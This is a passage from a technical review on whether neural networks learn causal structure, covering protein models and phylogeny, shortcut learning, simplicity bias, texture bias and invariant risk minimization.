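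Those reference distances come from the share of matching positions in aligned proteins. This share measures overall similarity, so a pheneticist could have supplied Phyla's training target. But the loss depends only on which division has the smallest total, and in the animal example counting mismatches gave the correct division. A similarity target can therefore teach a model about descent, except where convergent evolution or repeated changes have made distant relatives look too similar.

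Ektefaie and colleagues also trained Phyla on distances from inferred trees, and its scores were the same to two decimal places. They take this as evidence that Phyla has learned something more general than one measure of distance. But the two sets of distances may nearly always favour the same division, in which case the comparison can't show which one Phyla follows. Proteins for which the two disagree would be more informative. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Its model embeds proteins in a curved space with room for many branches, but its training also ties distances in that space to the share of positions at which the proteins differ.

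The training objective matters. When Ektefaie and colleagues trained Phyla's design only to fill in hidden amino acids, it scored 0.79 on TreeFam, worse than the 0.58 scored by the version trained on trees. The version trained on trees filled in only 11% of hidden amino acids correctly, compared with 30% for the other version. But the objective was not enough by itself. A small network trained with the same tree loss on ESM2's fixed embeddings scored 0.79 on TreeFam, worse than ESM2's original embeddings.

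Ektefaie and colleagues used Phyla to build a tree of about 3,000 organisms. It placed one member of Lokiarchaeota, a group of archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria), among bacteria and another among archaea. The one placed among bacteria has a ribosomal protein called S3, as do its neighbours on the tree, while the other lacks it, like its archaeal neighbours. The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect adaptation to extreme environments, and note that over 30% of one Lokiarchaeota genome comes from bacteria. As a classification by descent, though, the split looks like a mistake. Organisms can lose the same protein independently, and a cladist would not let one missing protein outweigh the evidence that put the two in the same group.

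### What else protein models contain

Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, looked for information about descent without requiring a model to produce a whole tree. They compared distances between embeddings with distances on evolutionary trees for 114 protein families. Distances from the largest version of ESM2, with 15 billion parameters, generally agreed best with the trees. The models captured broad relationships within a family much better than fine ones, and they seldom identified the same set of nearest relatives as the tree.

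Tule and colleagues also checked whether the amino acid frequencies of each protein could explain the models' agreement with the trees. In the models that process one protein at a time, early layers followed these frequencies most closely, while later layers agreed better with the trees. They then swapped amino acids among 80% of the positions within each protein. This leaves the frequencies unchanged, but ESM2's agreement with the trees fell significantly, so frequencies explain only part of the agreement for proteins. However, the shuffling also destroys any similarity between aligned positions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of that similarity from that of descent.

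A newer method uses attention weights, which determine how much each part of an input contributes to a layer's calculation for every other part. In *Species phylogenetics using intraprotein residue dependence inferred with protein foundation models*, Alibutud, Mowlaei and Kumar (2026) ran a small version of ESM on each protein separately, then compared the attention weights at matching positions. They built trees of 34 mammals from each of 20 proteins. On average, 39.8% of the branches were correct. Maximum likelihood did better by 29 percentage points for the five slowest-evolving proteins and by 19 for the five fastest.

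The first of the model's 12 layers gave the best trees, with about half of the branches correct. Alibutud and colleagues argue that the way amino acids depend on each other is a record of evolution. They may be right, but the first layer is also the closest to the raw sequence. Comparing these trees with one built by counting mismatches in the same proteins would help show how much the attention weights add.

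MSA Transformer, another protein model, takes as input an alignment in which each row is a protein and each column is a position. Some of its attention weights connect different proteins at the same position. Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, used these weights to predict the Hamming distances between proteins. In each of 15 families, the predictions accounted for at least 84% of the variation in distance among proteins left out of the fitting. A copy of the network with random parameters did far worse, so training had made the information more accessible. But Hamming distance measures resemblance, so the result does not establish that the model distinguishes resemblance from descent.

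Their second experiment addresses causes more directly. Amino acids at two positions may vary together because they touch in the folded protein, so a change in one favours a change in the other. They may also vary together because both changed in one ancestor and its descendants inherited the pair. Lupo and colleagues generated artificial alignments with known dependencies between positions, with and without a family tree, and tried to recover the dependencies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard statistical method fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the data included a tree, while MSA Transformer fell only from 0.75 to 0.68. The standard method had an advantage on the data without a tree, because a model of its own type had generated them. Even so, shared descent lowered MSA Transformer's score much less, which suggests that it partly separates the two causes of the same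 surface pattern.

*Domain loss enabled evolution of novel functions* investigates whether three-finger toxins, a large family of snake toxins, arose once or several times. A tree based on the similarity of the proteins' 3D structures implied several origins. Embeddings from a protein model supported a single origin, and so did the order of genes on the chromosomes, which is fairly independent evidence because genes usually pass to descendants along with their neighbours. The embeddings therefore matched the gene-order evidence of descent rather than structural similarity, though this is only one family and nobody observed its history.

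### Good distances, wrong branches

Goodfire measured distances, while the protein benchmark measured branching order. A model can do very well on distances and badly on branching order. Suppose eight species form two distantly related groups, A to D and E to H. The closest relatives are A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. The tree distance is 2 between closest relatives, 4 between other members of the same group, and 20 between groups. Now suppose a model's embeddings have the same three distances but pair the wrong species: A with C, B with D, E with G, and F with H.

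The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.99, mostly because of the large gap between the groups. But each tree has five internal branches, and the two trees share only the one that separates the groups. Their normalized Robinson-Foulds distance is 8/10 = 0.8, about as bad as the protein models' scores on TreeBase. Real distances are less extreme, and in the reproduction's sample of bacteria their distribution was roughly bell-shaped. Still, a correlation of 0.98 across thousands of species is compatible with many mistakes about which species are most closely related.

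The amount of data also differs. For a bacterium with four million letters of DNA, 5% of the genome is 200,000 letters. The proteins in TreeBase average 322 amino acids, and a short protein may not have changed often enough to show every branching. A single gene's history can also differ from that of the species that carry it. Alibutud and colleagues mention that some genes in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas have a different branching order from the species, because the three lineages separated within a short time. Goodfire's averages smooth out such differences between genes, but they also make letter frequencies more prominent.

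Supervision explains some of the remaining difference. Goodfire's highest score depends on a map trained with the evolutionary tree, while most of the protein models were scored without such supervision. Tule and colleagues also used evolutionary distances to select the most informative tenth of ESM2's output neurons, and agreement with the trees was usually highest with those neurons alone.

The distances between a model's embeddings could be accurate even if the embeddings don't capture the course of evolution. If the embeddings did capture it, a point between two related proteins might correspond to their common ancestor. *Ancestral Sequences Cannot be Accurately Reconstructed via Interpolation* reports that inferring ancestral sequences from such points fails for variational autoencoders, networks that compress a sequence into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it.

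### Which species researchers have sequenced

Training data contain far more sequences from some lineages than from others, and this can make inherited accidents look like biological rules. Suppose a database has 1,000 versions of a protein, and 900 of them come from one well-studied branch whose common ancestor happened to have the amino acid leucine at a certain position. The other 100 come from nine branches that have other amino acids there. A model trained to predict missing amino acids should give leucine a probability of about 90% at that position, which makes it look almost essential. But only one branch in ten has leucine, and the 900 sequences may reflect a single change in one ancestor.

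Arcadia Science argues that large biological models face the same problem as the smaller studies of related species that Felsenstein criticized in 1985, because they also compare evolutionary relatives. More data will not fix this if most of the new sequences come from the same branches. Researchers can instead give the model the evolutionary tree. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* describes a DNA model that takes aligned genomes and a species tree as input and predicts the effects of genetic variants better than previous methods on a wide range of tasks. Standard DNA models, despite their size, often do worse than classical evolutionary models on such tasks, which suggests that they do not reliably learn which similarities come from shared descent.

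Uneven sampling also affects tests of the models. In a sparsely sampled part of the tree, a species' 27 nearest neighbours may include very distant relatives, which distorts geodesic distances.

### A test that could settle the matter

A good test of Evo 2 would use distantly related bacteria with similar DNA letter frequencies. Researchers could choose insect-dwelling bacteria from several lineages, all rich in A and T, and a relative of each with more typical frequencies. They would sample the remaining species evenly across the tree and leave out the test branches when training any map. They could then build one tree from Evo 2's embeddings and another from the frequencies of four-letter DNA sequences. If only the second tree grouped the insect-dwelling bacteria together, Evo 2's embeddings would contain information about descent that those frequencies do not.

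The researchers could also scramble each genome while preserving its four-letter frequencies, then run it through Evo 2 again. If the species stayed in nearly the same positions, frequencies would be enough to explain the map. Bacteria that live in insects evolve quickly, which makes their true relationships hard to establish even with classical methods, so the test should include simulated genomes with a known history. The simulations could also make distant relatives similar at matching positions, so that the test separates descent from both aligned similarity and letter frequencies.

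Neither test would show whether Evo 2 uses lineage to predict DNA. Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention that replaces one species' lineage information with another's. If Evo 2 uses that information, its predictions for the next letters of a gene should shift towards the second species' version.

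## Why does training so often settle on surface features?

Training settles on surface features for two main reasons. In many data sets, a surface feature predicts the label better than anything else the network can extract from the input. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, also tends to find simple features first, even when a more complex one would predict better.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

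An invented example illustrates the first reason. A network has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training photographs. In 95% of the photographs, the background is the usual one for the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels. The network can also use the animal's shape, but this cue is right only 90% of the time because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

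The best way to combine such cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the cue is right, and add up the weights for each answer. The background has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and the shape has ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20. If a cow-shaped animal stands on sand, the background outweighs the shape, so the best answer is "camel". Counting gives the same result, because the cues conflict in 140 of every 1,000 training photographs, and the background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45.

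The best rule therefore follows the background whenever it conflicts with shape, and it is right 95% of the time. In a region where 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass, the same rule is right 5% of the time. A rule that used only shape would be right 90% of the time in both places.

A network that classifies photographs by their background has met its training objective by learning a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, which psychologists and educators have also seen in animals and students. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on such a correlation can lower the error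 on new data from the same source. A better optimizer would not remove the shortcut, but adding photographs from places with other backgrounds would make the network rely less on the background.

In this example, the background always determines the best label, but shape affects how confident the network should be. The background is right with probability 99.4% when the two cues agree and 68% when they conflict. The usual loss function for classification rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct labels. Using shape as well as background lowers the average loss from 0.29 to 0.17 bits per photograph, so training favours learning about shape too.

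### Simplicity bias

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a network would ignore a feature that predicts better than the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks do this, using data sets designed for the purpose. It defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, since a single cut separates the classes, while a feature along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

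Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the label better, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. In one data set with 50 features, a linear feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the other 49 had seven bands and predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. When the linear feature was included, they reached only about 95%, and randomizing that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. These networks still got at least 98% of the training examples right, presumably by memorizing many of those that the linear feature misclassified. Unlike the cow and camel shortcut, simplicity bias can lower a network's accuracy even on data like its training data.

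Shah and colleagues also made pictures, each with either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. This outcome may not be inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that use the vehicles on the same task, by treating a network's strongest components as its most important features.

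Shah and colleagues proved that simplicity bias occurs in a small network on a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition and proof. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) followed the process through training. Its inputs are lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different, so neither number predicts the label alone. The third number usually matches the label, and the rest are noise.

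Early in training, putting a little more weight on the third number immediately lowers the loss, so the weight grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently, and those examples then contribute little to the gradient, which leaves little pressure to learn the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third number matches the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even when the network has about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

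The proof applies only if mismatched examples become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer. When they make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that a network learns the shortcut faster at first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and α is how often the shortcut matches the label. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the true feature.

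More data can help, up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and the corrections to its predictions, and only the corrections grow with the number of examples. In the cow and camel example, using shape as well as background saves 0.115 bits per photograph. If describing a shape detector takes 10,000 bits, including it shortens the total description after about 87,000 photographs.

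Even then, the background would decide the label. Marty and colleagues also predict that very large data sets can make a network less robust, because learning complicated cues to where an example came from becomes worthwhile. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and with watermarks that varied by environment. The networks moved between features in the order the theory predicted.

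The training algorithm also affects simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that, in simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds similar stages in a simplified attention model. Spectral methods, which include the optimizer Muon, learn all the components at the same speed. This removes one kind of simplicity bias, but it may increase reliance on shortcuts, since misleading features can be more complex than useful ones. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that changing the parameters in larger steps reduces reliance on shortcuts.

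Some of the bias comes from the network's design. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes earlier work that estimated which functions a network would compute if its parameters were chosen at random and happened to fit the training data. These were largely the same functions that gradient descent finds.

### Shape and texture

The best-known experiments on surface features in image networks put shape and texture in conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to give photographed objects from 16 categories the texture of another category, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such pictures from images that four standard networks had all classified correctly. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.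 People were told there was no right or wrong answer, saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose a category.

When people chose one of the two categories in the picture, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the textures of the ImageNet photographs with the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the category that matched the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design had not prevented it from learning shape.

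Texture was also enough to do well on ImageNet. A modified network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct label in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Reliance on texture thus resembles reliance on grass and sand, which also usually predict the correct label in ordinary photographs.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pictures favoured this result. The added texture covered both the background and the object, and it often included pieces of the other category's shape. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled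 the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.

| Percentage of normal accuracy kept | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
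| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. But by their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the 6-by-6 column can't be compared directly with the texture column. Comparisons within a column are fairer. After the finer shuffle, a ResNet-50 with modern training keeps more than twice as much accuracy as the same design without it. CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, comes closest to humans.

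Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original conflict pictures are hard to recognize. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Kim and colleagues made clearer images that showed either a shape or a texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on much larger collections, preferred shape. However, showing shape and texture separately measures how well a network can use each, and a network that uses both equally well might still follow texture when they conflict.

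More recent tests have not settled the matter. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used conflict pictures again and found that standard image networks still mostly followed texture. *BareBones* (2026) tested vision-language models, both proprietary and open, on pictures with all colour and texture removed. This is a harsher test of reliance on texture, though a model could also score low because the pictures are strange.

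Texture or colour can be a better cue than shape. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Texture can distinguish a field from a residential area, and colour can be evidence of disease. Grouping animals by shape, on the other hand, would put dolphins with sharks. A network that relies on shape may therefore resemble human vision more closely but be no better at grouping things by their causes.

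### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a surface feature may still have learned a better feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a data set of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate.

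A network trained only on pictures whose background matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. But it scored 94% on birds against plain grey, almost as well as a network trained on pictures with grey backgrounds. It could recognize the birds, but a misleading background overrode what it had learned about them.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer of a trained network, training the new layer on a small set in which every combination was equally common. In effect, this makes a linear probe the network's new output. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men make up only 1% of the data, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

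The cow and camel example shows why this works. In a balanced set, the background is right half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the classification depends on shape. Accuracy rises from 5% to 90% on pictures where the association is reversed, but falls from 95% to 90% where it holds. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the mix of pictures in training, likewise fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

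The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have had features for recognizing birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern without pretraining, using pictures with a digit above an item of clothing. Even when the digit always matched the label and worst-group accuracy was 0%, a new last layer could classify the clothing well. It did much worse when the digit always matched the label but the pictures below were of cars and trucks, which were much harder to learn than the digits. A new last layer only reweights the features the network already has, so it can't recover one that training hasn't produced.

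Texture was also harder to correct than background. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted photographs raised its share of shape choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) offers a reason why last-layer retraining falls short. Many image networks average their features over the whole picture before the last layer, which mixes information about the object with information about its surroundings. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts.

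The method also depends on someone knowing which correlation to break. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement from retraining the last layer on examples as unbalanced as the original training data. Earlier work had suggested otherwise, but the methods that seemed to help had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

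### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

A larger network trained on the same photographs of cows and camels can avoid the shortcut if it recognizes shape better. If its shape cue is right 97% of the time, shape's weight rises to ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.48, more than the background's 2.94. The best rule then follows shape and is 97% accurate whether or not the background association is reversed. But suppose cows usually stand near a fence, and this cue also matches the animal 95% of the time, independently of the others. When the background and the fence are both misleading, their combined weight of 5.89 exceeds that of shape.

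Tests of models trained on pictures and captions fit this account fairly well. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were more robust to misleading visual correlations than simple classifiers, and that larger CLIP models were more robust than smaller ones. It also found over 220 failure cases, including pictures that CLIP misread because they contained writing. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports on a test in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. When both cues were misleading, the benefit of scaling became negligible.

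The original CLIP was pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures, but backgrounds still influenced it. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognized 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. When *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to only the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photographs, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 54 for CLIP. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that they tended to depend on such cues most in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models. Because models with different designs share these weaknesses, many of the weaknesses probably come from the data.

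Some estimates of how much models rely on background are probably too high. CounterAnimals is a set of photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP models do worse when the surroundings are uncommon. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their backgrounds and found that, for some models, this gap of about 6 or 10 percentage points hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the gap to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

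Shortcuts also persist in models that combine video and text. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested systems built on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In video clips where the words pointed to the wrong answer, the systems followed the words 53% to 65% of the time, but they solved 63% to 73% of the same cases without the words. Larger models did not do consistently better. All five models are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

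*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested larger models, including leading closed models of the time. Its questions came from mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o and covered 124 kinds of misleading correlation, such as the one between an object and the setting where it usually appears. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so models fail less often in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. Further training on artificial examples of some of these correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds left out of the training examples.

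## Which kinds of data favour causal structure?

The network in the cow and camel example relied on the background because the background predicted the label better than the animal's shape did in the training photographs. Different data can make shape the better predictor. Researchers have focused on data from varied environments, data that record interventions, and collections broad enough to cover most of the cases a model will be used on.

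### Varied environments

An environment is a source of data with its own correlations, such as one hospital, one camera or one region. In the original photographs, the background predicted the right category 95% of the time and the shape 90%. Suppose we add an equal number of photographs from a second environment, where the background is right only 70% of the time. Across the combined set, the background is right 82.5% of the time, so its weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.825/0.175) ≈ 1.55, below shape's 2.20. The best rule now follows shape whenever the two conflict, and this rule is right 90% of the time even where the usual backgrounds are reversed.

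The new region only has to supply more than a fifth of the data to push the background's accuracy below 90%. But it has to be different enough, because if the background were right 92% of the time there, no number of extra photographs would change the rule.

The background would still affect the network's confidence. In the combined set, a label that both cues support is right 97.7% of the time. In a region where the background is right only 5% of the time, such a label is right 32% of the time, because when the cues agree there, both are usually wrong. A network could therefore label most cases there correctly and still be most confident about its mistakes.

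Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test called Colored MNIST that has the same structure. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers switched the label on a random quarter of the pictures, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way on both training environments got 17.1% of the test pictures right, while one trained on grey versions got 73.0%.

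*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that when a third training environment was added in which the colour matched the label 70% of the time, several training methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than elsewhere. When the colour matched 20% of the time instead, most of that gap disappeared. The arithmetic from the cow example predicts both outcomes. If the three training environments are the same size, the colour is right 80% of the time in the first case, more often than the digit, but only 63% of the time in the second.

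Varied environments can also favour causal kinds. In the earlier example of finned swimmers, guesses based on the broad category became much less accurate in waters with mostly cetaceans, while guesses based on lineage did not. Data from waters with different mixes of animals can therefore favour lineage over the broad category. Photographs of the same waters from ten different cameras would not favour lineage in this way, because changing the camera does not change the mix of animals.

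### Invariant risk minimization

Pooling data from different regions discards information about how each feature's reliability varies between them. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in two regions, while background does so 95% of the time in one and 92% in the other. Ordinary training will rely on background because it is more accurate in both regions. Yet the difference between the regions suggests that background's reliability isn't stable, while shape's accuracy is the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to use that difference.

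IRM divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. If *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, the goal is to

minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that, in every environment *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than *w*.

Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition. In the cow example, a representation that keeps only the background fails the condition, because the best classifier is 95% confident in one region and 92% confident in the other. A representation that keeps both cues also fails, because when the cues agree, the right confidence is 99.4% in one region and 99.0% in the other. A representation that keeps only shape meets the condition. One that discards everything also meets it but has a higher loss, so IRM selects the shape representation.

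The condition is hard to enforce exactly, because checking it means finding the best classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. In this practical version Φ produces the final score, and training minimizes

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ],

where *w* is now just a number that multiplies every score. If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, close to the 75% that the digits allow. Accuracy in the training environments fell from 87.4% to 70.8%, since the network gave up a cue that was useful there.

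Arjovsky and colleagues connect this kind of stability with causation. Suppose a target equals its cause plus some noise, and an effect of the target equals the target plus a little noise of its own. The effect may predict the target better than the cause does. In their example, the best formula using both gives the effect a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in another, because the amount of noise differs. The best formula using only the cause is the same in both. A predictor must use only the target's direct causes to stay the same across every environment that interventions could create without changing how the target depends on those causes.

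The connection is weaker with photographs. A cow's shape does not make it a cow. Shape passes the test because its relation to the label is stable, but a surface feature's relation to the label can be stable too. If everyone who labelled the photographs called dolphins fish, a fin would be an excellent invariant feature for predicting the label "fish".

### Objections to the method

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examined a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of the two, IRM finds the best predictor based on fixed features if there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, it relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those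 features has a lower training loss than the ideal one. This severely limits IRM on photographs, which could have thousands of environmental features and come from a handful of sources. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires more environments as the number of dimensions grows, though two were often enough in their experiments.

The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly satisfies the IRM penalty and almost matches the ideal predictor on the training environments, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in any environment that is different enough. Where the correlations are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reply that this example needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize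 them. This restriction on the theorem is fair, but it may not be very reassuring in practice, since a network can often identify the camera that took a photograph.

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault in the practical version of IRM, using an example similar to the cow one. One cue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The other is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training, exact IRM and practical IRM all follow the more reliable cue, so they give the same labels, but with different confidence. Their test losses are 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.18 for exact IRM and 0.38 for practical IRM, so practical IRM does worse than ordinary training. Its penalty checks only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would help. A rule that still uses the unreliable cue can pass that check, in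 some cases even with infinitely many training environments.

IRM also requires information about which environment each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that this information is often missing and describes methods that try to infer a division into environments from the data.

### Does it beat ordinary training?

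*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the largest early comparison of training methods, suggested that invariant risk minimization (IRM) does no better than ordinary training in new environments. The paper introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets, each divided into several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, each time holding out one environment for testing. On the held-out environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%.

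Even on Colored MNIST, IRM had no advantage, with 51.8% accuracy against 52.0%. It won, 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose settings such as λ by checking accuracy in the hidden environment. In real use, nobody has labelled data from the unfamiliar environment. Pictures held back from the training environments are a poor substitute, because using colour improves a network's score on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

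Later work mostly strengthened the case for ordinary training. *ERM++* (2023) tuned it more carefully and beat all the recent methods it was compared with on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) looks back on a later edition of DomainBed with 14 methods and attributes most of the gains reported in earlier papers to inconsistent testing. But pretraining complicates the comparison. Most of the DomainBed networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the standard definition of the task doesn't specify how to treat this.

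A more basic reply is that these data sets rarely test what they are supposed to test. For example, one network might classify by background and another by shape, getting 95% and 90% right on photographs like the training set. In a new region where the background is right 92% of the time, the background network still scores higher, and someone looking at the scores would conclude that relying on backgrounds does no harm. The shape network scores higher only if the background's reliability falls below 90%.

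*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out general conditions of this kind. If a test can expose reliance on misleading correlations, models that do better on familiar data should not consistently do better on unfamiliar data, but on most of the leading data sets they do. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) contrasts these with a collection of chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often already had a chest tube. A model that relied on the tube would miss patients who had not yet been treated.

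An average can also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the best models on familiar data did worst. Some groups made up more than half of their test set. Any search for failures will find some, but these groups contained examples with related content, which suggests the models shared particular shortcuts.

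This reply weakens the evidence against IRM but provides little evidence for it. IRM could still fail on a suitable test, and DomainBed's result on Colored MNIST, where the correlation does reverse, is not encouraging.

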